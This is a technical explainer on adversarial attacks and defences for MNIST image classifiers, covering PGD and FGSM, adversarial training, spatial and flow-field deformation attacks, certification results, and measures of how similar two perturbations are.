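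The gradient at pixel 3 is 0.05 − 0.4δ₁, which turns negative once pixel 1 has risen by more than 0.125. The table shows PGD starting from δ = 0, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

| Step | Gradient at pixel 3 before the step | Perturbation after the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.01 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.254 |
| 3 | −0.03 | (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.3) | 0.383 |
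| 4 | −0.07 | (0.3, −0.3, 0, −0.3) | 0.390 |
| 5 | −0.07 | (0.3, −0.3, −0.1, −0.3) | 0.397 |
| 6 | −0.07 | (0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.3) | 0.404 |
| 7 | −0.07 | (0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 0.411 |

PGD first raises pixel 3, as FGSM does, and then lowers it. From step 4 on, the projection holds the other three pixels at the bound while pixel 3 continues down. The final perturbation is the best one in the ball, differs from FGSM's at one pixel out of four, and gains about 11% more. If PGD had stopped after three steps, when the step sizes added up to ε, pixel 3 would still have been at +0.1.

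A random start would not change where this attack ends, given enough steps, because the gradient at pixel 1 is positive everywhere in the ball. It would matter if pixel 1's linear coefficient were 0.05, the same as pixel 3's, instead of 0.8. From a zero start, the perturbations at both pixels would then rise to 0.1 and then to 0.2, where both gradients are negative. Both would fall back to 0.1, where the gradients are positive again, and the attack would alternate between these two points forever. Changing the two pixels this way never raises the loss by more than 0.006, whereas raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 would raise it by 0.036. Either pixel can be the one raised, with the same loss. A random start usually makes the two perturbations different enough for PGD to reach one of these two solutions.

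PGD also loops like this on real networks. Doldo and colleagues found that when the attack fails, fixed-step PGD often starts cycling through the same few perturbations, always on the boundary of the ball. Once it returns exactly to an earlier perturbation, every later step repeats too. Stopping there cut computation by up to 96% without changing whether the attack succeeded on any image.

### Training on PGD examples

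Mądry and colleagues wanted a network that would keep its loss low even at the worst image in each ball. They wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over the labelled digits. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch of digits, PGD computes perturbations against the current weights, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed digits. One run of PGD per digit is enough, because the digit gets a new random start each time it comes up again.

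Lowering the loss at one perturbed digit may not lower the worst loss in its ball, since another point could become the worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, addresses this concern. If δ* is the only perturbation that attains the maximum, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at δ*. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, because the network has kinks where hidden units switch on and off, and PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, in which the loss on attacked training digits fell steadily.

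FGSM examples take far less compute to generate than PGD examples, but a network trained on them can learn to recognise them. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes networks that classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. In one ImageNet experiment, accuracy was 86% to 89% on FGSM images and 77% on unaltered ones. FGSM's formula uses the true label, so the perturbation can reveal it, an effect known as label leaking. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect at large ε. One of their FGSM-trained networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, scored 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

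PGD training failed on very small MNIST networks, with as few as two filters in the first layer. They learned only to give the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training worked on them. PGD training is also slow. Goodwin and colleagues needed 9.1 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per batch, compared with 1.2 hours without any attack. Using a single step from a random start cut the PGD training time to 2.9 hours. With the Euclidean bound they used, the single-step network was more accurate than the seven-step one under small perturbations but less accurate under large ones.

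### The MNIST results

Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After standard training, it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table gives the accuracy of the same architecture after adversarial training at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
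| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD on the difference between scores | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| FGSM, computed on a second copy | 1 | – | 96.8% |
| PGD, computed on a second copy | 40 | 1 | 96.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 points and raised accuracy under FGSM by 89 points. The strongest attack lowered accuracy 6.3 points further than FGSM did, using 2,000 gradients per digit instead of one.

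On a standard network, the gap between the attacks can be much larger, so a network can seem fairly robust under FGSM when it has almost no robustness. Mandal attacked a VGG-16 network, a much deeper design pre-trained on other images, and found 72.7% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 but 1.2% under PGD. At ε = 0.5, accuracy under FGSM was still 40.5%, far above the limit of about 11% for that bound.

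*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses this design. It reports accuracy under 50-step PGD of 0.29% after standard training and 93.86% after PGD training. Attacking only the least stable 20% to 30% of each training batch barely lowers accuracy under attack, to between 93.5% and 93.7%. So most of the PGD examples that the original recipe computes for MNIST seem unnecessary.

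### 100,000 random starts

Adversarial training works only if PGD comes close to the highest loss in the ball. A neural network's loss can have many local maxima, and an attack that stops at a low one leaves little error for training to correct. To see where PGD ends up, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image, and ran it from each point until the loss levelled off.

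For each image, the final losses of the PGD runs clustered closely, without outliers. This held for both standard and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. The runs found different maxima, since their perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. On the straight line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

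Ten images are a small sample, even with many starts per image. All the runs also followed the same rule, so their agreement is weak evidence about maxima that this rule rarely reaches. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. The clustered losses also aren't identical. With 100 steps, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%, presumably because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label for some digits.

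### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustering that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses gradients of the loss but not their rates of change, will find significantly better maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to security in cryptography, which holds only against attackers with limited computing time.

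Their own MNIST network has been a good test of the conjecture. *mnist challenge* (2017), by Madry, Makelov and colleagues, ranks attacks on a released network that they had trained in the same way. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. By the time the contest closed in 2022, the best specialised attack, from 2021, had reduced it to 88.00%. That is only 162 more errors out of 10,000 digits, which fits the conjecture well for this network.

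Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD works less well on other networks when they retested published defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They blamed PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is very confident, the gradient of that loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD then leaves the pixel unchanged. This happened at almost every pixel on one CIFAR-10 network. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made PGD effective again.

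Croce and Hein's alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and returns to the best image found so far. They ran it with cross-entropy and with a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. One defended MNIST network kept 30.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and none against the other. Both versions use only gradients, so the conjecture can't hold for gradient attacks in general, because the choice of loss can matter more than the number of steps or restarts.

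The step size seems to matter less. Across 43 networks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed-step version, which also used momentum. Doldo and colleagues dispute that the adaptive steps help, and report that fixed-step PGD often does as well or better. On ImageNet, fixed-step PGD usually came within 1% of the accuracy found by a combination of attacks that required much more computation. Their experiments used photographs rather than MNIST, but in both papers the difference between adaptive and fixed steps was usually small.

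Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It was the best or joint-best single attack on all nine defended MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56% with 5,000 queries per digit, while the challenge's PGD entry had needed 5,000 gradients to reach 89.62%. This was surprising because Mądry and colleagues had expected their guarantee to be even stronger against attackers without gradients. The result doesn't refute a conjecture about gradient attacks, but it suggests that gradients on MNIST are a poorer guide than they appeared, possibly because the trained network's thresholding filters hide them, as the later version of their paper suggests for Euclidean perturbations.

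PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a network's accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on its true robustness, and the gap varies between networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. It found one for every digit on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which PGD had failed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows an 8 that withstood PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1, although an exact solver found a perturbation within the same bound that made the network classify it as a 2. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) used another optimisation method and found adversarial examples for 30% of the images on which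 PGD had failed.

In May 2026, *SDM* (2026) presented a new attack that requires full access to the network. It has state-of-the-art success rates and uses about as much computation as earlier methods. Such rankings need some caution because, as *AttackBench* (2024) notes, each new attack beats its predecessors under a different experimental setup. *AttackBench* instead compares attacks with the same limit on queries.

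PGD remains a standard test. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε and three restarts on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The loss levelled off before the last step, much as Mądry and colleagues had seen. But the average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose accuracies under attack differed substantially. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first mistake. A flat loss curve shows only that PGD has stopped making progress, so a network's robustness has to be measured another way.

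## Spatial attacks: rotation, translation and flow fields

A spatial attack, unlike FGSM and PGD, fills each pixel of the new image with a value taken from elsewhere in the original. The attacker can move the whole digit at once or bend it by giving each pixel its own displacement.

The bound ε doesn't suit these attacks, because shifting a digit by one pixel can change a background pixel next to a stroke from 0 to 1, although the digit looks the same to a person. Attackers instead limit the movement, by capping the angle of rotations and the distance of translations. For free-form bending, they usually penalise uneven displacement, which makes neighbouring pixels move together.

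### Rotating the picture or the input vector

The FGSM paper also mentions a rotation, but of a different kind. Goodfellow and colleagues found that rotating x by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples. Here x is the list of 784 pixel values, treated as an arrow in a space with 784 dimensions. Rotating it by an angle φ gives

x′ = cos φ · x + sin φ · ‖x‖₂ · n,

where n is the unit vector along the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to x. A typical digit has a Euclidean length of about 9, so a rotation of 10° produces a perturbation about 1.6 long. It changes the brightness of pixels roughly in proportion to their gradients and leaves every stroke where it was, so it is a pixel attack. Turning the picture by 10°, by contrast, moves the end of a stroke ten pixels from the centre by 1.7 pixels.

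Goodfellow and colleagues also tried vector rotations for adversarial training. Unlike the sign function, a rotation changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training can account for how changing the weights changes the attack. The regularising effect was much weaker than with FGSM examples, perhaps because the rotated examples were easier to classify.

### Bilinear interpolation

After a rotation or a small shift, most pixels need a value from a point between the original pixels. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe the usual procedure. For each pixel of the new image, the program applies the transformation in reverse to find the matching point (a, b) in the original, then computes a value there by bilinear interpolation:

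value at (a, b) = Σ x_q · max(0, 1 − |a − a_q|) · max(0, 1 − |b − b_q|)

The sum runs over all pixels q, where x_q is the pixel's value and (a_q, b_q) its position. Only the four pixels around the point have non-zero weights, and the weights add to 1. The result is a weighted average, so it stays between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

Suppose the point is (10.25, 7.5), with column 10 black and column 11 solid ink. The two pixels in column 10 each have a weight of 0.375 and the two in column 11 each have a weight of 0.125, so the value is 0.25. Moving the point right by 0.1 raises the value to 0.35. The derivative with respect to horizontal position is the difference between the two columns, which is 1 here.

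In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) worked out these derivatives to build a module that lets a network straighten or crop its own input. The module cut a convolutional network's error on rotated MNIST digits from 1.2% to 0.7%. Because the derivatives exist almost everywhere, an attacker can backpropagate past the pixels to the displacements or the angle and use the gradients to choose how to move the image.

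### Three numbers instead of 784

The simplest spatial attack rotates the digit by an angle θ and then shifts it by δu and δv pixels. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, about a tenth of the image's width. They filled any empty space with black. The rotation can move ink farther than the shift. A 30° rotation moves a point ten pixels from the centre by 5.2 pixels.

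They searched for the worst combination of the three numbers in three ways:

- The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts. Each step is 1% of the parameter's range.
- The worst-of-10 search tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- The grid search tries five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings. The shifts are 1.5 pixels apart and the angles 2° apart.

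Only the gradient search needs access to the network's weights. A grid is practical because there are so few parameters.

### The MNIST results

The target was a convolutional network that averages its final features over all positions. The table shows its accuracy under each search and on a single random setting, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
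|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| Random, wider limits | 99.34% | 99.31% | 98.74% | 98.49% | 96.95% |
| Worst of 10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | – | – | 97.32% |
| Worst of 10, wider limits | 99.42% | 99.39% | – | – | 97.88% |

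The standard network handles a typical rotation and shift fairly well, but it misclassifies about three quarters of the digits at one or more grid settings. If every digit had the same 5.8% chance of failing at a random setting, accuracy on the worst of ten random settings would be 55%, but the measured accuracy was 73%. Some digits must therefore fail at many settings and others at few or none. Engstrom and colleagues found that around 10% of the digits failed at a fifth or more of the grid settings.

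Much of the damage requires combining shifts and rotations. Grid searches over shifts alone left the standard network with 89.80% accuracy, and over rotations alone with 70.98%. Together, these two searches fooled the network on at most 39% of the test digits, while the full grid fooled it on 74%. The network therefore classified at least a third of all digits correctly under every tested shift and every tested rotation separately, but misclassified them under some combination.

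Training on max-norm PGD examples made the network far more vulnerable to shifts: its accuracy was 34.13% under the grid of shifts alone. The training made almost no difference to accuracy under rotations alone, which was 72.03%. Under the full grid of shifts and rotations, the network classified about one digit in eighty correctly.

The gradient search missed this weakness. The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate than the standard one under that search, 81.23% against 79.84%, but the grid search reduced its accuracy almost to zero. PGD on pixels had been much more reliable against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

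### Why the gradient search fails

The gradient search computed 200 gradients per digit but found fewer errors than ten random guesses. Its steps were long enough, since 200 steps of 1% of each range can cross that range twice. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and a sideways shift for a few images. The loss had many low local maxima, where an uphill search stops too early. MNIST digits had fewer of these than photographs did, but their loss had large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction.

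The chain rule helps explain the flat regions. The rate at which the loss changes with the angle is

∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ · ∂xᵢ/∂θ,

where gᵢ is the input gradient at pixel i and ∂xᵢ/∂θ is the rate at which rotation changes that pixel. FGSM can choose each pixel's sign separately, so every pixel adds to the linear gain. A rotation changes all the pixels together through a single number, so positive and negative terms can cancel. When the network is confident, the gᵢ are also very small.

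Interpolation is also a problem because its derivatives depend only on the four nearest pixels. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls this a major drawback. A black pixel three pixels from the nearest stroke has a derivative of zero, even though a shift of three pixels would cover it with ink. The derivatives also jump when the reading point passes from one group of four pixels to the next. A gradient therefore describes the effect of moving a digit by a fraction of a pixel, but fooling the network may require moving it several pixels.

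With only three parameters, an attack is more likely to get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. In pixel space, PGD can leave a point that is a maximum along three directions by moving along any of the other 781. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, combined a six-parameter version of rotation and translation with a separate displacement for every pixel, and reported a much smoother loss surface. This fits the explanation, but their evidence is loss plots for CIFAR-10, and the added displacements also let the attacker bend the image.

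### What augmentation repairs

Data augmentation with random rotations and shifts of each training image raises MNIST accuracy under the grid attack from 26.02% to 95.79%, or to 96.95% if training uses wider limits of 40° and 4 pixels. Clean accuracy doesn't fall. The rotated and shifted digits evidently still contain enough information to identify them, so the standard network's errors come mostly from its training.

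Engstrom and colleagues improved on this by trying ten random settings for each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. This follows the same idea as PGD training but replaces the unreliable gradient search with random sampling. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training and reaches 97.88% with the wider limits.

They also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of an image and take a majority vote. Voting lowered the standard network's accuracy under the grid from 26.02% to 18.80%, but raised the accuracy of the network augmented with the wider limits from 96.95% to 97.65%.

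Augmentation works less well on photographs. It raised accuracy against the grid-search attack from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. MNIST's plain backgrounds and centred digits probably make it an unusually easy case.

### Flow fields

A flow field gives each pixel its own displacement, so the attacker can bend one part of a digit and leave the rest alone. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack of this kind called stAdv. For the pixel at (u, v) in the adversarial image, the flow (Δu, Δv) gives the point in the original from which to read its value:

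x_adv(u, v) = value of x at (u + Δu, v + Δv)

In a flow-field attack, each pixel in the new image has an arrow pointing to a location in the original, and bilinear interpolation gives the pixel its value from that location. Because the arrows point back to the original, ink moves in the opposite direction to the flow. For MNIST, the attacker chooses two numbers for each pixel, or 2 × 784 = 1,568 in total.

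stAdv is a targeted attack. Write sᵢ for the network's score for digit i and t for the wrong digit that the attacker wants. The adversarial loss is

L_adv = max( max over i ≠ t of sᵢ − sₜ, κ )

The inner part measures how far the target's score is below the highest other score. Xiao and colleagues set κ = 0, so this loss stops falling once the target's score reaches the highest other score.

A second term measures how unevenly the pixels move:

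L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √[ (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ]

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. The attack looks for the flow field that minimises L_adv + τ · L_flow, with τ = 0.05 in the main experiments. It uses L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients to choose better steps.

The penalty depends only on differences between neighbouring displacements. Shifting the whole digit by three pixels adds no penalty, because every pixel has the same displacement. Rotating the whole grid by 30° makes the displacements of each pair of neighbours differ by 0.52 pixels. With four neighbours per pixel, fewer at the borders, the weighted penalty is about 78, which is probably more than the score gap the attack has to close. The penalty therefore discourages large rotations in stAdv but not large shifts.

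In principle, the local derivatives that hamper gradient searches over rotations also affect the optimiser. But it has far more degrees of freedom, and a displacement of about a pixel is often enough.

### How often stAdv succeeds

Xiao and colleagues attacked three MNIST architectures, A, B and C, which classify 98.58%, 98.94% and 99.11% of unaltered digits correctly. They then attacked versions trained on adversarial examples with a max-norm bound of 0.3. The table gives the success rates.

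| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.95% | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| FGSM examples | 32.62% | 50.17% | 30.44% |
| Examples from several networks | 48.07% | 46.14% | 28.82% |
| PGD examples | 48.38% | 49.82% | 28.13% |

FGSM and an optimisation-based pixel attack each succeeded at most 9% of the time against the same defended networks. The comparison favours stAdv, because both pixel attacks had to stay within the bound used to train the networks, while stAdv had no limit on pixel changes. The results show that defences built for max-norm perturbations protect much less well against deformations, but not that stAdv is the stronger attack for a given amount of visible change, since there is no common measure of that change.

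Blurring each image before classification, by averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 square, restored accuracy on the stAdv digits to between 59% and 80%. But when Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the network they attacked, stAdv succeeded nearly every time.

The largest displacements tend to lie along the edges of the digit. This is because moving the sampling point within a black area or a solid stroke doesn't change the interpolated pixel value, so the adversarial loss has no gradient there and only the smoothness penalty affects the flow. In one example, where the network classifies a 0 as a 2, the flow points in different directions at different places on the outline.

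Xiao and colleagues argued that people hardly notice the deformations, partly because handwriting varies in similar ways. Their human study used photographs, shown beside the originals for two seconds. Viewers picked the adversarial image as more realistic in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) gave viewers unlimited time and asked whether two photographs were the same. Viewers answered yes for 87% of identical pairs but only 51% of pairs with an stAdv image, so careful viewers can often spot the distortion. Aydin and colleagues' own attack moves only colour information, so it doesn't apply to grey MNIST digits.

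Spatial attacks also have to move pixels farther on MNIST than on photographs. When Xiao and colleagues tuned the penalty to find the smallest deformation that worked, the root-mean-square displacement was about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, whose images are nearly the same size. The displacement varied widely from digit to digit.

### ADef and the size of the deformation

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, measured the movement in pixels. Their attack searches for a small flow field with a linear approximation, much as FGSM does for pixel values. Let f be a wrong digit's score minus the true digit's score, which is negative while the network is right. The attack computes a two-part vector at each pixel p,

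D_p = (∂f/∂x_p) · (slope of the image's brightness at p),

and sets the displacement there to

−f · D_p / Σ |D_q|²

According to the linear approximation, this raises f to exactly 0, and no field with a smaller sum of squared displacements would do so. The attack smooths the field with a Gaussian blur, deforms the image and repeats until the network misclassifies the result. In each round, it considers every wrong digit and targets the one that needs the smallest movement. The slope in D_p is zero wherever brightness is constant, so these displacements also concentrate on edges.

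Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. On two standard MNIST networks, ADef fooled 99.85% and 99.51% of the digits that the networks had classified correctly. The largest displacement in a digit averaged 1.20 pixels on the first network and 1.08 on the second, and the attack took about seven and four rounds. For two ImageNet networks, the average was below 0.6 pixels, even though those images are roughly ten times as wide.

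How far the pixels must move depends on the target class. In one example, getting the network to classify a 9 as a 4 took a maximum displacement of 0.57 pixels, while getting it to classify the same 9 as a 1 took 2.53 pixels. Some deformed digits had begun to look like the target, such as a 4 whose top had curved towards the shape of a 9. In those cases the attack has partly changed the digit itself, so the network's answer is less clearly a mistake.

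### Does PGD training help?

PGD training made Engstrom and colleagues' network much worse at handling shifts, but it helped against flow fields in the other two studies. Alaifari and colleagues found that ADef's success rate fell to 6.67% on one PGD-trained network and 20.35% on another. The second network has the same architecture as Xiao and colleagues' network C, on which stAdv succeeded 28.13% of the time after PGD training. That rate is higher than ADef's even though stAdv had to produce a particular wrong digit, possibly because stAdv has no cap on displacement.

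Training on ADef's own deformations worked less well. ADef still fooled the networks trained this way on 54.16% and 45.07% of digits, and PGD fooled them on every digit. Alaifari and colleagues called the result remarkable but wanted similar tests on ImageNet before drawing conclusions.

Sun and colleagues trained several MNIST networks on PGD examples, varying the number of PGD steps, and then attacked them with flow fields and with a general form of rotation and translation. With more PGD steps in training, accuracy under the flow attack rose steadily, while accuracy under rotation and translation tended to fall. In their explanation, flow attacks mostly rearrange pixels in small areas where brightness changes sharply, while rotations and translations move the whole shape. They suggest that PGD-trained networks rely on global shape, which makes them less sensitive to local rearrangement.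 Their evidence for this comes from photographs.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that max-norm robustness can conflict with robustness to rotations and translations in an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, laid out on a grid. A small rotation or translation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it. Whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels give 49 possible positions. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all those positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but small max-norm changes to many weak features can then fool it. If it relies on the strong feature instead, it withstands max-norm changes but becomes vulnerable to movement. Real digits don't divide so neatly into strong and weak features, so the proof doesn't show that every MNIST network must face this conflict.

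### Hard limits in place of a penalty

A penalty makes attacks hard to compare, because the final distortion depends on the weight τ and the image. Later work therefore put fixed limits on the flow field. The attack by Sun and colleagues works like PGD, taking sign steps on the displacements and clipping each displacement to a fixed range. One version of Aydin and colleagues' attack keeps every displacement below one pixel in each direction, which lowered its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.1% to 88.8%.

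Limiting only how far pixels move still allows unnatural images. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, point out that if each pixel moves independently by up to one pixel, the result can look obviously pixelated. They limit both how far each pixel moves and how much neighbouring displacements differ. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, compute a single flow field to fool a network on many photographs. They too limit the differences between neighbouring displacements, with a cap of 0.1. Above 0.1, straight lines in some photographs became visibly curved.

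Hard limits also make proofs possible. Ruoss and colleagues computed the range of values each pixel can take under any permitted flow, then checked whether any image within those ranges could change the network's answer. They tested 100 MNIST digits on a small PGD-trained network. The table gives the share they proved safe with their more exact solver.

| Largest movement along either axis | Any flow | Neighbours differ by at most 0.1 | Neighbours differ by at most 0.01 |
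|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.4 pixels | 89% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.5 pixels | 76% | 85% | 88% |

These proofs cover only movements well below the 1.1 to 1.2 pixels that ADef typically needed on standard networks. They also exclude most rotations, because a 2° rotation moves a point that is 14 pixels from the centre by half a pixel.

*DeformRS* (2021) certifies 90% of MNIST digits at a radius of 2 pixels by classifying many randomly deformed copies of each digit. The radius is the Euclidean length of the entire flow field. Shifting all 784 pixels by 2 pixels produces a field of length 2 × 28 = 56, so the guarantee covers only deformations too small to see.

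### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use exhaustive searches to test for harmful shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tries every combination of horizontal and vertical shifts on a grid, in whole-pixel and half-pixel steps, and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies every shifted version correctly. Deformation attacks are also used in medicine. To help plan facial surgery, *AutoFFS* (2026) bends scans by moving a set of control points until a group of classifiers gives the target label.

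*TASTE* (2026) compared rotations and translations on MNIST after padding the digits to 64 by 64 pixels so that shifts would not cut anything off. Translations left a convolutional network's accuracy unchanged, while rotations lowered it further as the angle grew. Rotations also reduced accuracy more than translations in the standard network of Engstrom and colleagues, although *TASTE* did not search for the worst rotation or translation for each digit.

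Grid searches don't test the settings between grid points, so recent work has tried to prove robustness over whole ranges. Cohen and colleagues enclose each pixel's value, as a function of the angle, between two straight lines. They fit the lines to sampled angles, then move them far enough apart to cover any value between the samples. Running these calculations on graphics processors made them up to 526 times as fast as in the earlier method that Cohen and colleagues built on.

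*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends such proofs to changes in camera position, which distort the picture's perspective. With changes of up to 5° on MNIST benchmark networks, it verified 61 cases for rotating the picture, but only 25 for swinging the camera sideways and 5 for tilting it up or down. The paper concludes that even PGD-trained networks can be highly vulnerable to changes of this kind, although a failed proof doesn't establish that an adversarial example exists.

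## What it means for two perturbations to be similar

Two attacks on the same digit produce two perturbations, each a list of 784 changes. Calling the perturbations similar can mean at least five things:

- As pictures, they resemble each other to the eye.
- As vectors, they point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high.
- They push most pixels the same way, so their sign agreement is high.
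- They change the same pixels.
- They make the network give the same wrong label.

One of these can hold while another fails.

The comparison has to use the perturbations rather than the adversarial images, because both images contain the same digit. Suppose the digit has Euclidean length 9 and two perturbations each have length 2.8, the maximum at ε = 0.1 before clipping. Even if the perturbations are perpendicular to each other and to the digit, the two adversarial images have a cosine similarity of 0.91.

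### Cosine similarity and sign agreement

For two perturbations a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇₈₄b₇₈₄) / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂).

Cosine similarity is 1 for perturbations in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Length has no effect, so halving every change in one perturbation leaves the score the same. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that, on a photograph classifier, perturbations from an untargeted attack had an average similarity of 0.174 to those from a targeted attack, an angle of about 80°. When the untargeted attack switched to a fixed target partway through, the similarity rose to 0.865, or about 30°.

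Sign agreement is the share of pixels that both perturbations change in the same direction. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly use the equivalent Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sign patterns differ.

If every pixel changes by exactly +ε or −ε, either measure determines the other. Suppose the signs disagree at a share p of the n pixels. Each agreeing pixel adds ε² to the top of the fraction and each disagreeing pixel subtracts ε², which makes (1 − 2p)nε² in total. Both perturbations have length ε√n, so the bottom is nε². The cosine similarity is therefore

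1 − 2p.

In the four-pixel example with an interaction, the final FGSM and PGD perturbations disagree at one pixel, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. For ±ε patterns, 75% agreement and a cosine of 0.5 are the same result, although 75% agreement sounds much closer.

The formula fails when the changes differ in size. In the first four-pixel example, the FGSM step and the raw-gradient step had the same sign at every pixel, but their cosine similarity was only 0.75.

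Many published cosine similarities are computed between gradients rather than perturbations. Durgule compares the gradients at successive PGD steps. Values near 1 mean the direction is stable, values near 0 mean it is changing rapidly, and negative values mean the attack is swinging back and forth. GradAlign, a training method that *SORA* (2026) describes, compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compares the FGSM and PGD perturbations themselves.

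The cosine similarity of two gradients isn't interchangeable with that of their FGSM perturbations, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and their entries are roughly normally distributed, their signs disagree at arccos(0.9)/π, or 14%, of the pixels. The two FGSM perturbations then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

### Where the measures disagree

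Two perturbations can share a pattern that isn't visible in either one. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked ImageNet classifiers with several methods and compared the perturbations inside the outline of the pictured object. On a single network, the perturbations looked like noise, and the average similarity between two methods was 0.13 to 0.31. When they averaged each method's perturbations over 270 networks, the object's outline became visible and the similarities rose to between 0.40 and 0.58.

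A simple model explains part of this. Suppose each perturbation is a common pattern plus unrelated noise. The noise adds almost nothing to the numerator of the cosine similarity but lengthens both vectors, so the similarity equals the common pattern's share of the squared length. At a similarity of 0.2, noise makes up four fifths of the squared length, enough to hide an outline. But if the noise were independent from network to network, averaging the perturbations over 270 networks should have raised the similarity above 0.97. Either the methods also differ in ways that averaging doesn't remove, or part of what they share on one network is specific to that network.

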